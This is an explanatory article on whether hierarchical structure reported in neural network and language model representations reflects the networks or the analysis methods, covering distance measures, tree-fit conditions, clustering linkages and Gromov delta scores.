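# Whether hierarchical structure found in neural network representations depends on the method of analysis

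## What does it mean to call a representation hierarchical?

A neural network turns each input into lists of numbers, which researchers call representations. Related inputs tend to get similar lists, so the lists partly show how the network has organised what it learned. Many researchers report a hierarchy in these representations, in which dog and cat sit under mammal, mammal and bird under animal, and oak under plant. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (Nava and Wyart, 2026) lists findings of this kind for both simple word embeddings and large language models. Psychologists were already fitting trees to people's judgments of similarity in the 1970s, and much of today's vocabulary comes from their work.

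A tree in a published figure may reflect the network, the text the network learned from, or the method used to draw the figure. It is hard to tell these apart, partly because people use "hierarchical" to make several different claims.

### Representations and the distances between them

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It represents each token as a vector (a list of numbers), and each layer in turn replaces that vector with a new one. The word "dog" therefore has one representation per layer, and these representations change with the sentence around it.

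The last step works differently. Park, Choe and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, describe it as a meeting of two vectors. The layers turn a text x into a final vector λ(x). The model also stores one fixed vector γ(y) for each token y that it can produce, the unembedding vector. To score "dog" as the next word, the model multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the products, which gives their inner product. It then converts the scores of all tokens into probabilities:

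P(y | x) = exp(λ(x)·γ(y)) / Σ exp(λ(x)·γ(y′)), with the sum running over every token y′ in the vocabulary.

Unembedding vectors are convenient to study because they do not vary with context, but they are only one part of the model. Park and colleagues state that their results concern the model's final step and do not cover its inner layers. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2026) adds that the approach cannot handle anything longer than one token, such as "Babe Ruth". Showing that a middle layer has a hierarchy therefore requires separate evidence.

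Researchers compare two vectors by computing a distance between them. Euclidean distance is the straight-line distance between their end points. Cosine distance is one minus the cosine of the angle between them, so it ignores their lengths. A vector's nearest neighbour can depend on the choice of distance. Suppose that dog is (4, 3), cat is (8, 6) and eagle is (3, 4). In Euclidean distance, dog's nearest neighbour is eagle, which is about 1.4 away, while cat is 5 away. In cosine distance, its nearest neighbour is cat, which is 0 away because both vectors point the same way, while eagle is 0.04 away.

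### Five claims under one word

Researchers who call a representation hierarchical may be making any of these claims:

- The grouping claim: items fall into groups, and any two groups are either nested or disjoint. Dog and cat form a group inside a larger one that also holds eagle and trout, while oak stays outside.
- The distance claim: the distances between items equal the lengths of paths along the branches of some tree.
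- The sum claim: the vector for a specific concept equals the vector for the general concept plus an independent part, where "independent" means at a right angle. Muchane, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures*, write "corgi" as "dog" plus "corgi, given dog".
- The activation claim: a feature for the specific concept is active only when the feature for the general concept is active. A feature here is a learned unit that switches on for some inputs and stays off for the rest.
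- The use claim: the model relies on the hierarchy when it computes its output.

All five need a reference hierarchy, and the usual one is WordNet, a hand-built database of English that groups synonyms into sets and links the sets by "is a kind of" relations. Park and colleagues took 593 noun sets and 364 verb sets from WordNet, keeping only those with at least 50 words in the Gemma model's vocabulary. They define one concept as falling under another when all its words are also words of the other. For example, "mammal" falls under "animal" because every word for a mammal is also a word for an animal.

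Even this reference, WordNet, is not quite a tree, because its nouns can have more than one parent. "Dog", for instance, falls under both "canine" and "domestic animal". Nava and Wyart had to reduce the network to a tree, so they kept the parents that place each word as deep as possible below the root. Favouring shallow placement would have given them a different tree.

### Trees as statements about distances

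The claim about distances can be stated exactly and tested with four items. Its strictest version is the ultrametric, which Morán Ledezma (2026), in *Spectral Geometry and Heat Kernels on Phylogenetic Trees*, defines by a stronger triangle inequality: the distance from x to z may not exceed the larger of the distances from x to y and from y to z. This is equivalent to the three-point condition, which requires the two largest distances in every triple of items to be equal. Such distances correspond exactly to rooted trees in which every leaf is equally far from the root. The requirement is severe because, as Corter and Tversky (1986) point out in *Extended Similarity Trees*, any two members of a group must be equally similar to each item outside it. Dog and cat, for example, must be exactly the same distance from oak.

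An additive tree relaxes this requirement. In *Additive Similarity Trees*, Sattath and Tversky (1977) let branches have any length and define the distance between two items as the length of the path joining them. The corresponding test is the four-point condition. Four items can be split into two pairs in three ways, and each split gives a sum of the two within-pair distances. The two largest of the three sums must be equal. *Metric Testing* (2026) restates Buneman's 1974 theorem that distances meeting this condition for every four items (repeats allowed) all fit a single tree.

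A star tree is the limiting case. Every item connects directly to one central point, so no two items share a branch and all three sums are equal.

The table applies both tests to made-up distances among dog, cat, eagle and oak. It lists the sums in this order: dog–cat plus eagle–oak, dog–eagle plus cat–oak, and cat–eagle plus dog–oak.

| Distances | dog–cat | dog–eagle | cat–eagle | dog–oak | cat–oak | eagle–oak | Three sums | Three-point | Four-point |
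|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ultrametric tree | 2 | 4 | 4 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 8, 10, 10 | holds | holds |
| Additive tree | 2 | 7 | 7 | 6 | 6 | 9 | 11, 13, 13 | fails | holds |
| Star tree | 4 | 4 | 6 | 4 | 6 | 6 | 10, 10, 10 | fails | holds |
| Evenly spaced line | 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2, 4, 4 | fails | holds |
| Groups, no tree | 2 | 4 | 5 | 9 | 8 | 8 | 10, 12, 14 | fails | fails |

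The additive tree is the ultrametric tree with eagle's branch made 3 units longer. This breaks the three-point condition, because the distances among dog, eagle and oak are now 7, 6 and 9, but the four-point condition still holds. Half the gap between the smallest sum and the other two is the length of the branch that separates dog and cat from eagle and oak. That branch has length 1 in the first two rows and length 0 in the star tree.

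An additive tree has no root until someone chooses one. With the root on oak's branch, the second row separates the animals from oak. With the root on the middle branch, it separates dog and cat from eagle and oak, though every distance stays the same. Corter and Tversky's program offered several rules for placing the root, because the placement affects how people interpret the tree. The distances are also symmetric, so dog is as far from animal as animal is from dog, whereas "is a kind of" holds in only one direction. *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?* (2026) requires any lexical hierarchy to have a direction. Its test reverses the two words in a sentence and checks whether a classifier trained on the model's vectors reverses its answer. The models represented the two directions unequally, favouring the step from specific to general.

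### How one claim can hold while another fails

The last three rows of the table show that forming groups and fitting a tree's distances are separate properties. A star tree passes the four-point test perfectly but contains no groups. A line also passes, since it is a special case of an additive tree, as Victor, Aguilar and Waraich (2023) note in *Ordinal Characterization of Similarity Judgments*. Words ranked by the size of the thing they name would therefore fit a tree exactly, although a ranking is not a taxonomy. In the bottom row, dog and cat are closer to each other than to anything else, and all three animals are closer to one another than to oak, but no tree reproduces the distances.

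Human similarity ratings can also fail the test. Corter and Tversky asked 39 people to rate the similarity of nine drawn faces, which combined three shapes with three expressions. People found two faces similar if they shared either a shape or an expression. For the top-heavy and bottom-heavy faces, each with a smile and with a neutral look, subtracting the ratings from 9 to get distances gives three sums of about 4.0, 5.7 and 10.9, so the two largest are far from equal. The best additive tree grouped the faces by shape and accounted for 58% of the variance. A tree with extra markings for expression accounted for 99%. The plain tree was not wrong about shape, but it could not also show expression, because the two classifications cut across each other. Concepts often cross in this way. Dogs and trout are different kinds of animal, but both can be pets and both can be food.

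The sum claim, that each concept's vector is its parent's vector plus an independent part, does not guarantee that siblings group together either. Suppose the animal and plant vectors each have length 1 and are at right angles. Let dog be animal plus 10 units in a new direction, cat be animal plus 10 units in another, and oak be plant plus 1 unit in a third. The new directions are at right angles to each other and to the animal and plant vectors. The Euclidean distance from dog to cat is then √200, about 14.1, but the distance from dog to oak is √103, about 10.1. The large parts specific to dog and cat outweigh what the two share. Cosine distance barely restores the expected order, with 0.990 from dog to cat and 1.000 from dog to oak.

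*Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) reports cases where features have the activation pattern of a parent and child but unrelated meanings. The paper studies sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a representation as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. In one case, a general feature responded to words about time, such as "today" and "morning". A feature for "Republican" and "Democrat" counted as its child under the usual activation test, because the time feature switched on, though only weakly, whenever the political one did.

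The claim that a model uses a hierarchy differs most from the others, because geometry alone cannot establish it. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained small models on strings of nested brackets, where the true hierarchy is known at every position. A probe, meaning a small model trained to read a property out of the vectors, recovered nesting depth fairly well, with a correlation of 0.67 on the harder tasks. Deleting the directions the probe had found did not reduce the models' accuracy. Blocking the one attention link between a closing bracket and its matching opening bracket cut accuracy on distant pairs by 97 percentage points, compared with about 1 point for a random link. The researchers caution against concluding that the models ignore depth, because other interventions showed that the deleted kind of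 information helps to set up that link.

Large language models show a similar gap, though its size varies widely. Sakata and colleagues learned a vector for each parent category, then tested whether it identified the parent of a new item and whether shifting the model's internal state along it changed the model's answer. For organisms in Qwen3 14B, the vector identified the parent 80% of the time, but shifting along it changed the answer only 12% of the time. In the smaller Llama 3.2 3B, the figures were 90% and 65%. Successful shifts are much more informative than failed ones, because a failure could mean either that the model may not use the hierarchy or that it may use it along slightly different directions.

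### What "depends on the method" can mean

Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* that every inference about how a network works depends on measurement choices, and that those choices are part of the evidence. A finding of hierarchy can depend on such choices at three points.

The method of analysis can affect whether any hierarchy appears. Suppose the star tree has branches of length 1, 2, 3 and 5 for dog, cat, eagle and oak. There are three ways to split the four items into two pairs, and the distances within the pairs add up to 11 each time, so no two items share a branch. A hierarchical clustering program, which keeps merging the closest groups under some rule for the distance between groups, will still join dog to cat, then add eagle, then oak. This result matches the textbook taxonomy, but it comes entirely from how far each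 item lies from the centre.

Sometimes the structure is real, but the method determines the form it takes. When Corter and Tversky measured how often people confused the nine faces in a naming task, instead of asking how similar the faces looked, expression became the main division of the tree and shape the secondary one. The choice of root and the choice of WordNet parents have similar effects.

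Conclusions about a model can also depend on how researchers interpret the hierarchy, even when they agree on every measurement. Nava and Wyart accept that hierarchical geometry in language models is real and robust. They dispute that it reveals a mechanism dedicated to hierarchy, because they find the same geometry in simple word vectors computed from counts of which words occur together.

These distinctions matter for monitoring and changing models. Engineers steer models by adding a concept's vector to the internal state. If the sum claim is true of the model, adding "animal" makes animals more likely without changing the odds of mammal against bird. If the right angle came from the analysis, adding the vector may have unintended effects. A monitor that tracks a general feature, such as one for weapons, will detect talk of rifles only if the activation claim holds for that pair. Deleting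 the directions in which a probe found some piece of knowledge may leave the model's behaviour unchanged, as in the brackets example.

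## Why does hierarchical clustering return a tree for any data?

The clustering program that turned a star tree into the textbook taxonomy, in the example above, was working correctly. Hierarchical clustering arranges items in a tree, and the procedure has no step that could end with the answer "no tree here". The usual version is agglomerative, which means that it builds the tree from the bottom up. It starts from a table of distances between n items:

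1. Put each item in a group of its own.
2. Find the two groups with the smallest distance between them and join them, recording that distance as the height of the join.
3. Work out the distance from the new group to every other group.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until one group remains.

A dendrogram is a drawing of these joins. Each join reduces the number of groups by one, so n items always give n − 1 joins. A thousand random vectors produce 999 joins, and so do the vectors for a thousand animal names. Getting a dendrogram is therefore not evidence of hierarchy. Evidence has to come from further analysis, such as the cophenetic correlation, which measures how closely the dendrogram's heights match the original distances, or significance tests, which check whether a split is clearer than chance would produce.

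Step 3 needs a rule, called the linkage, for the distance between two groups. *Characterization, Stability and Convergence of Hierarchical Clustering Methods* (Carlsson and Mémoli, 2010) defines the first three rules below for groups A and B, where |A| is the number of items in A. The fourth, Ward linkage, appears in *Interpreting Layered Neural Networks via Hierarchical Modular Representation* (Watanabe, 2018).

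- Single linkage takes the closest pair: min d(a, b), over all a in A and b in B.
- Complete linkage takes the farthest pair: max d(a, b).
- Average linkage takes the mean over all pairs: Σ d(a, b) / (|A| |B|).
- Ward linkage takes the increase in squared distances from items to their group's mean that the join would cause: (|A| |B| / (|A| + |B|)) × ‖mean(A) − mean(B)‖².

Ward's formula multiplies the squared distance between two groups' means by a factor that is 1/2 for two single items and 50 for two groups of 100. For the same distance between means, joining the large groups increases the within-group sum of squares 100 times as much. Ward linkage therefore tends to build groups of similar size and to make its last joins at very large heights in the tree, whatever the data.

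### Five points with no groups

Five points on a line at 0, 1, 2.1, 3.3 and 4.6 do not form separate groups, because the gaps between neighbours grow gradually from 1 to 1.3.

| Linkage | First join | Second join | Third join | Last join |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single | 0 and 1, at 1 | adds 2.1, at 1.1 | adds 3.3, at 1.2 | adds 4.6, at 1.3 |
| Complete | 0 and 1, at 1 | 2.1 and 3.3, at 1.2 | adds 4.6 to the second pair, at 2.5 | {0, 1} and {2.1, 3.3, 4.6}, at 4.6 |
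| Average | 0 and 1, at 1 | 2.1 and 3.3, at 1.2 | adds 4.6 to the second pair, at 1.9 | {0, 1} and {2.1, 3.3, 4.6}, at 2.83 |
| Ward | 0 and 1, at 0.5 | 2.1 and 3.3, at 0.72 | adds 4.6 to the second pair, at 2.41 | {0, 1} and {2.1, 3.3, 4.6}, at 9.63 |

The trees first differ at the second join. Single linkage uses the distance to the nearer member of the pair {0, 1}, so the point at 2.1 is 1.1 away and joins the pair. Under complete linkage, which uses the farther member, the same point is 2.1 away from the pair but only 1.2 from 3.3, so it joins 3.3 instead.

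Single linkage adds the points one at a time, which at least resembles the data. The other three linkages produce two groups, split between 1 and 2.1, the second-narrowest gap on the line. Many readers would still take the Ward tree as a sign of two real clusters, because its last join is four times as high as the one before. The agreement among the three linkages does not amount to three separate confirmations here, because all three penalize extending a group that is already wide.

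Shifting the points slightly moves the split. If each point moves by at most 0.4, so that they sit at 0, 1.3, 2.5, 3.6 and 4.6, complete linkage now groups the middle point with the two points to its left.

The order in which the items are listed can also change the tree. When two pairs are equally close, most programs join whichever pair comes first. Carlsson and Mémoli give an example with five items under complete linkage. After items 1 and 2 have joined, item 3 is equally far from that pair and from item 4. Depending on how the program breaks this tie and a later one, the final split is {1, 2, 3} against {4, 5}, {1, 2, 5} against {3, 4}, or {1, 2, 3, 4} against 5. They remove the dependence on order by joining all tied groups at once, though the resulting tree can have fewer than n − 1 joins for n items.

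### What the analyst decides before clustering

The table of distances already depends on several choices. For the earlier vectors dog (4, 3), cat (8, 6) and eagle (3, 4), clustering joins dog to eagle first under Euclidean distance and dog to cat first under cosine distance. Two routine steps in preparing the data can each change which pair joins first.

Normalising divides each vector by its length. Dog and cat both become (0.8, 0.6), so clustering by Euclidean distance now joins them first, as clustering by cosine distance did. *Probing clustering in neural network representations* (Nguyen and Kornblith, 2023) found that normalising made clusters of image representations match the true classes more closely, and used it throughout.

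Centring subtracts the average of all the vectors from each one. This doesn't change Euclidean distances, but it can change cosine distances greatly. The average of the three vectors is (5, 4.33), and subtracting it turns dog into (−1, −1.33), cat into (3, 1.67) and eagle into (−2, −0.33). The cosine distance from dog to eagle is now 0.28, while from dog to cat it is 1.91, close to the maximum of 2. Clustering by cosine distance now joins dog with eagle, whereas before centring it joined dog with cat.

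Both versions are valid. Cosine distance compares the directions of items from the origin, or from the average item if the data are centred. That average depends on which items are in the list, so adding fifty plants to a list of animals changes the centred cosine distances among the animals.

Adding an item can change how the others are grouped, even though the distances between them stay the same. With a sixth point at 1.5 added to the original five, complete linkage joins 1 to 1.5, adds 2.1, joins 3.3 to 4.6, and then adds 0 to the first group. The final split is {0, 1, 1.5, 2.1} against {3.3, 4.6}, whereas 2.1 was grouped with 3.3 and 4.6 before. Average linkage gives the same result. In a study of word vectors, adding a few more bird names could have the same effect.

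### Why single linkage is stable and the others can jump

In every dendrogram, the height at which two items first share a group defines a new distance between them. These new distances always form an ultrametric, so clustering replaces the measured distances with ultrametric ones, even if the measured distances were not close to ultrametric.

For single linkage, the replacement has a simple formula. Consider every chain of items that leads from x to y, and note the longest hop in each chain. The single-linkage height is the smallest of these longest hops:

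u(x, y) = min over chains x = x₀, x₁, …, xₖ = y of max d(xᵢ, xᵢ₊₁)

On the original line, the points 0 and 4.6 are 4.6 apart, but a chain through the other points connects them with no step longer than 1.3, so they join in the tree at height 1.3.

This u is the largest ultrametric that never exceeds the measured distances d. If v is another such ultrametric, then by the stronger triangle inequality, v(x, y) is at most the largest v between consecutive points on any chain from x to y. That value is at most the chain's longest hop, as measured by d. One of these chains has u(x, y) as its longest hop, so v(x, y) is at most u(x, y).

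The method's stability follows from the same formula. Suppose that no distance changes by more than η. The longest hop in the chain that gave u(x, y) then grows by at most η, so the new height is at most u(x, y) + η. Swapping the old and new distances in this argument gives the same bound on any decrease, so no height changes by more than η.

Complete linkage has no such guarantee. In the shifted version of the five points, no distance changes by more than 0.4. The height at which the second and third points join rises from 1.1 to 1.2 under single linkage, but falls from 4.6 to 1.2 under complete linkage. Carlsson and Mémoli show that an arbitrarily small change in the data can cause such a jump. With points at 0, 1 and 2, and tied groups joining at once, complete linkage joins all three at height 1. Moving the last point to 2 + ε makes it join at height 2 + ε, however small ε is. Carlsson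 and Mémoli also adapt this example to average linkage.

They also prove that single linkage is the only method that meets three conditions. In a dataset of two items, the items must join at a height equal to the distance between them. No items may join below the smallest distance in the data. Shrinking distances must never raise the height at which two items join. Complete linkage breaks the last condition in a triangle with sides AB = 5, AC = 3 and BC = 4. A and C join at height 3. If AB shrinks to 2, A joins B first, and C then joins them at height 4 even though AC and BC haven't changed.

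Single linkage is stable, but it cannot distinguish a long string of points from a compact cluster. It gives the same tree for points spaced 1 apart along a line as for points that are all at distance 1 from one another, because every join happens at height 1 in both cases. A few items lying between two groups can also merge them early. This chaining effect leads most practitioners to prefer average or complete linkage. Carlsson and Mémoli acknowledge that the method with the best theoretical properties is generally regarded as a poor choice in practice.

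The guarantee also limits how much the heights of the joins can change, but not how much the shape of the tree can change. Single linkage builds its tree from the left end of the original line, but from the right end after the shift. This reverses the order of joins even though no height moves by more than 0.3.

The classical bound limits how far heights can move but not how many of them move. Mazumder, Roy and Rathore (2026) prove in *On Hamming-Lipschitz Type Stability of the Subdominant (Minmax) Ultrametric* that changing one distance among n items can alter on the order of n² heights. Suppose that 1,000 items form two tight groups of 500 whose closest members are 10 apart. Reducing one distance between the groups to 2 lowers the height of all 250,000 pairs with one item in each group.

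Researchers tested single-linkage clustering on image representations from DINO, a vision network trained without labels, after compressing the vectors to 20 dimensions. The heights in a single-linkage dendrogram depend only on the minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that connects all the items. The researchers sharply lengthened a tenth of these links. Lengthening the links that separate the most pairs of items changed far more heights than lengthening links chosen at random. A few distances can therefore determine the main branches of a single-linkage dendrogram.

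### What Kleinberg's theorem rules out

Kleinberg (2002), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Clustering*, proved that no clustering method can have three reasonable properties together. The theorem concerns methods that return a single partition, meaning one division of the items into groups with no levels. The properties are:

- Scale invariance: multiplying all distances by the same positive number leaves the groups unchanged.
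- Richness: every possible partition is the answer for some set of distances.
- Consistency: shrinking distances within groups and stretching distances between them leaves the groups unchanged.

This theorem applies when a researcher cuts a dendrogram to obtain "the categories" in a network. Cutting at a fixed height violates scale invariance. For example, a single-linkage cut at 1.15 on the original line gives the group {0, 1, 2.1} and two single points, but the same cut gives five single points if all the distances are doubled. Cutting to get a fixed number of groups violates richness, because partitions with any other number of groups are impossible.

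A cut at a fixed fraction of the largest distance avoids both problems but violates consistency. For points at 0, 2 and 4, cutting the single-linkage tree at 40% of the largest distance puts the cut at 1.6, so each point is its own group. If the last point moves to 10, the cut rises to 4 and the points at 0 and 2 merge, even though no distance between groups has shrunk.

Kleinberg's theorem is compatible with data whose groups are so distinct that every sensible method finds them, so it does not prove that clusters are always arbitrary. It also does not apply to whole dendrograms with their heights. For those, Carlsson and Mémoli found a unique method that meets their conditions, whereas Kleinberg found none that meets his. Adopting their method means accepting their condition on shrinking distances and tolerating chaining. When a network's tree is cut into categories, the number of categories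 depends on the cutting rule as well as the network, so a claim about that number should come with the rule and the results of other rules.

### A cost for comparing trees

The linkages are recipes, and it is often hard to tell what goal each recipe serves. Dasgupta (2015), in *A cost function for similarity-based hierarchical clustering*, proposed starting from the goal instead. His cost function gives a score to any tree, however someone obtained it:

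cost(T) = Σ sᵢⱼ × (number of items in the smallest group of T that contains both i and j)

The sum is over all pairs of items, and sᵢⱼ is the similarity of items i and j. A pair adds more to the sum if its items are first joined in a large group, so a tree with a small sum joins similar items early, while their groups are small.

For the original five points, let the similarity of two points be 5 minus their distance. The single-linkage tree then has a cost of 101.2, and the tree that complete, average and Ward linkage share has a cost of 99.2. The lowest cost among the 105 possible trees with two branches at every join is 98.3. The tree with that cost splits {0, 1, 2.1} from {3.3, 4.6}, a division that none of the four linkages produced. The three costs lie within 3% of one another, which is consistent with data that has no groups.

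Two properties make the cost useful for judging hierarchy. If the items fall into parts with no similarity between them, the lowest-cost tree must separate those parts first, as *Hierarchical Clustering* (2017) notes. If all pairs are equally similar, every tree has the same cost, which *An Improved Cost Function for Hierarchical Cluster Trees* (2018) describes as intuitive because no shape deserves preference. The second property also means that replacing the 5 in the example with a larger number adds the same amount to every tree's cost and does not change their ranking. Other ways of turning distances into similarities can change the ranking, so the choice of distance still matters.

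Finding the lowest-cost tree is NP-hard, so in practice nobody can expect to find it quickly for large sets of items. Greedy merging, which takes the best available join at each step, can miss it. *Data Structures & Algorithms for Exact Inference in Hierarchical Clustering* (2020) compares the greedy tree with the lowest-cost tree on a small graph from earlier work on the limits of average linkage. Their costs were 44.08 and 40.08, respectively.

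*A Revenue Function for Comparison-Based Hierarchical Clustering* (2022) describes a guarantee for average linkage in terms of revenue, which is n times the sum of all similarities, minus the cost. If no similarity is negative, average linkage achieves at least a third of the highest possible revenue. This guarantee is weak support for interpreting individual branches. Every data set also has a lowest-cost tree, just as it has a dendrogram, so the cost can rank two proposed trees without showing that either reflects structure in the data.

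### Dendrograms as evidence about brains and networks

Neuroscientists used dendrograms on the visual cortex before the current work on deep networks. Kiani, Esteky and colleagues (2007), in *Object Category Structure in Response Patterns of Neuronal Population in Monkey Inferior Temporal Cortex*, clustered images by the responses they evoked in several hundred neurons. Kriegeskorte, Mur and colleagues (2008), in *Matching Categorical Object Representations in Inferior Temporal Cortex of Man and Monkey*, then compared monkey recordings with human brain scans for the same 92 images. In both species, the top split separated animate from inanimate objects. The clustering procedure does not force two separate sets of measurements to share a top split. However, many of the shared images showed faces and bodies, so a different selection of objects might produce a different tree.

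A step taken before clustering can determine the resulting tree, as an early example with network units shows. In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) trained identically designed image networks from different random starting points and asked whether they learned the same features. For the first layer, they fitted a model that predicted each unit of one network from a few units of the other. They then used the prediction weights as similarities and clustered all 192 units from two networks by average linkage, which required 191 joins. Most of the lowest joins paired one unit from each network, and the researchers interpreted these pairs as the units that best predict each other.

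The similarity table that Li and colleagues built, however, contained zeros between different units of the same network. The largest weight therefore always linked units from different networks, so the mixed pairs at the bottom of the tree result largely from how they built the table. The strength of the weights is better evidence of shared features than the pairing is. In a separate analysis that matched units one to one, they varied the similarity measure and found that mutual information gave much the same pairs as correlation. They drew the tree with one linkage method, warned that greedy merging could be suboptimal, and explored a less greedy method on the correlations.

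Watanabe clustered the hidden units of small networks to find out what each part of a network does. One network recognised handwritten digits, and another predicted the prices of taro, radish and carrot from the previous 36 months. Watanabe described each hidden unit by its correlations with every input and output, then applied Ward linkage to these correlations. In the digit network, one of four large clusters correlated positively with pixels in the shape of a 6 and negatively with pixels in the shape of a 7. Another large cluster divided into three smaller ones, each with its own mix of digits.

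Two units with exactly opposite correlations do the same job with the sign reversed, so Watanabe flipped signs to make the units' descriptions as similar as possible. The paper shows the dendrograms with and without this step, and clusters join at lower heights with it. It also compares the results with those of matrix factorisation, which sorts units into a preset number of groups and yields no tree. Watanabe did not vary the linkage. He mentions single and complete linkage but uses Ward because it had worked well in earlier experiments, and he acknowledges that there is no way to determine which criterion represents a network best. Anyone can check the description of an individual cluster against its correlations, but the nesting of small clusters inside large ones has no comparable support, because Ward linkage would have nested them whatever the data.

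In *Learning Hierarchical Visual Representations in Deep Neural Networks Using Hierarchical Linguistic Labels*, Peterson, Soulos and colleagues (2018) made a more informative comparison by changing the network's training. One image network had learned 1,000 specific labels, such as "Dalmatian". Another had learned 308 everyday labels, such as "dog", for the same kinds of images. The dendrogram for the first network showed no clear structure. The dendrogram for the second had three main branches: dogs, other natural things, and artificial things. The labels did not specify whether a thing was natural or artificial.

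Clustering returns a tree for both networks, so the useful evidence is the difference between the trees, which suggests that the networks' representations differ. The cause of that difference is a little less certain, because the researchers used a pretrained first network but trained the second from scratch. They also fine-tuned each network on the other kind of label, and both resulting dendrograms resembled the one for everyday labels. The study varied the labels but did not compare linkages. The choice of images also visibly affected the results. Peterson and colleagues point out that dogs have a main branch to themselves because they make up more than 10% of the image collection.

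The researchers in the same study also ran a test that needs no clustering, comparing similarities between the networks' vectors with people's similarity ratings for 7,140 pairs of images. The network trained on everyday labels accounted for 57% of the variance in the ratings and the one trained on specific labels for 38%, which supports the view that their representations differ. But a network that learned everyday labels first and specific labels afterwards reached only 41%, despite its orderly dendrogram. In earlier work, a different network trained only on specific labels had matched the 57% figure. A clear tree is therefore a poor guide to how closely a network's similarities match human ones.

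Nguyen and Kornblith compared linkages on the same representations. They trained a network using only the labels of broad classes, each made up of four narrower classes, and tested whether clustering within a broad class recovered the narrower ones. They measured purity, the share of images that belong to the most common narrower class in their cluster. On one data set, purity was 0.27 for single linkage, 0.32 for average, 0.34 for complete and 0.37 for Ward. With four equally common classes, putting all the images in one cluster would score 0.25, so anyone who tried only single linkage would have found almost no sign of the narrower classes. K-means, which produces flat groups rather than a tree, also scored 0.37.

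Nguyen and Kornblith chose Ward linkage because of these scores and used it to compare networks with one another, which is a fair use. But a researcher who picks the linkage whose tree looks most like WordNet cannot then present the resemblance as a finding. Nguyen and Kornblith also repeated the training from different random starting points. These runs recovered the narrower classes about equally well, but for most layers they grouped the images very differently, so the fine branches in the dendrogram of one trained network may be missing from the dendrogram of another.

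## Can a score of tree fit be trusted in thousands of dimensions?

Hierarchical clustering returns a tree for any data, so researchers who want evidence of hierarchy need a measurement that can show when a tree fits poorly. Several scores measure how well a set of distances fits a tree, but some become misleading in the hundreds or thousands of dimensions that network representations have, where points with no structure can score almost perfectly.

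### Four scores

The cophenetic correlation is the ordinary correlation of the measured distances between pairs of items with the heights at which a dendrogram joins those pairs. For the star tree from earlier, with branches of length 1, 2, 3 and 5 for dog, cat, eagle and oak, average linkage joins dog and cat at 3, then adds eagle at 4.5 and oak at 7.

| | dog–cat | dog–eagle | cat–eagle | dog–oak | cat–oak | eagle–oak |
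|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| Height of join | 3 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 7 | 7 | 7 |

Both rows have a mean of 5.5. The squared deviations from the mean add up to 17.5 for the distances and 15 for the heights, and the products of the paired deviations add up to 15. The correlation is therefore 15 / √(17.5 × 15), or 0.93, even though no two items share a branch. Much of this correlation comes from oak being far from everything else. The five ungrouped points on a line score 0.61 with the same linkage.

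*The Remarkable Simplicity of Very High Dimensional Data* (Murtagh, 2018) uses a score that needs no dendrogram. In an ultrametric, the two longest sides of every triangle are equal. Murtagh samples triples of points and checks whether the two largest angles of each triangle agree to within 2 degrees, a tolerance needed because measured sides are almost never exactly equal. The score is the share of triangles that pass. Both equilateral triangles and isosceles triangles with a short base pass.

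Gromov's delta, also called Gromov hyperbolicity, comes from the four-point condition, under which the two largest of the three sums are equal. The excess measures how far four items are from meeting it:

excess = ½ × (largest sum − middle sum)

Delta is the largest excess over all sets of four items, and average delta is the mean excess. Delta is zero exactly when some tree reproduces all the distances (Houedry, Martin-Baillon and colleagues, 2025, *Bridging Arbitrary and Tree Metrics via Differentiable Gromov Hyperbolicity*). The term "hyperbolicity" comes from hyperbolic space, a curved space in which volume grows exponentially with distance, much as the number of branches does in a tree.

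Delta grows with the units of measurement, so researchers usually divide it by the diameter, which is the largest distance in the data:

relative delta = 2 × delta / diameter

*On the Hyperbolicity of Small-World and Tree-Like Random Graphs* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2012) notes that delta is at most half the diameter, so relative delta lies between 0 and 1. In the earlier "groups, no tree" example, the three sums were 10, 12 and 14 and the largest distance was 9, so delta is 1 and relative delta is 2/9, or 0.22.

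Dividing by the diameter makes the score sensitive to outliers. Suppose a fifth item, "justice", is 90 away from each of the other four. Delta is still 1, but the diameter is now 90. Relative delta therefore falls to 0.02, even though the original four items fit a tree no better than before. For average delta, researchers often divide by the average distance instead, which reduces this sensitivity.

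### What networks score

Khrulkov, Mirvakhabova and colleagues (2019), in *Hyperbolic Image Embeddings*, brought relative delta into the study of image networks. They calculated it from the Euclidean distances between the features that three standard networks computed for four image collections, averaging each score over 10 samples of 1,000 images. The scores ranged from 0.17 to 0.26, and the researchers concluded that the data were strongly hyperbolic because these values are much closer to 0 than to 1. They used this result to argue for adding hyperbolic layers to image networks. They also had separate evidence for such layers, which improved accuracy on many tasks.

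Comparing relative delta with 1 is misleading because Euclidean distances cannot produce a value above about 0.59. If P, Q and R are the three sums, from largest to smallest, the parallelogram inequality and Ptolemy's inequality together give P² ≤ Q² + R² for any four points in Euclidean space. Q is therefore at least P/√2. Since P is at most twice the diameter, relative delta is at most 2 − √2, which the corners of a square reach. The middle of the possible range is about 0.29, and all the image scores are closer to that than to zero.

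Khrulkov and colleagues tested their method on a random tree, which scored 0, and on points from three curved surfaces. Points from a hyperbolic disk scored 0.18, and points from a sphere, with distances measured along its surface, scored 0.97. All three surfaces were two-dimensional, so the test could not show how the method scores features with hundreds of dimensions or more.

Two shortcuts can also lower the measured delta. A sample of 1,000 points contains about 41 billion sets of four, so Khrulkov and colleagues fixed one point and examined only the 166 million sets that include it. The true delta can be up to twice their result, although they describe the result as independent of the fixed point. The second shortcut, measuring only a sample of the data, can miss the set of four that determines delta. Houedry and colleagues give the example of a large tree with four extra points attached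 far from the main structure. Those four points may determine delta but will rarely appear together in a small sample.

Researchers still use the score in much the same way. *Lorentz Framework for Semantic Segmentation* (2026) reports an average relative delta of about 0.3 for text embeddings and describes the embeddings as tree-like. For Euclidean distances, 0.3 would be the middle of the score's range.

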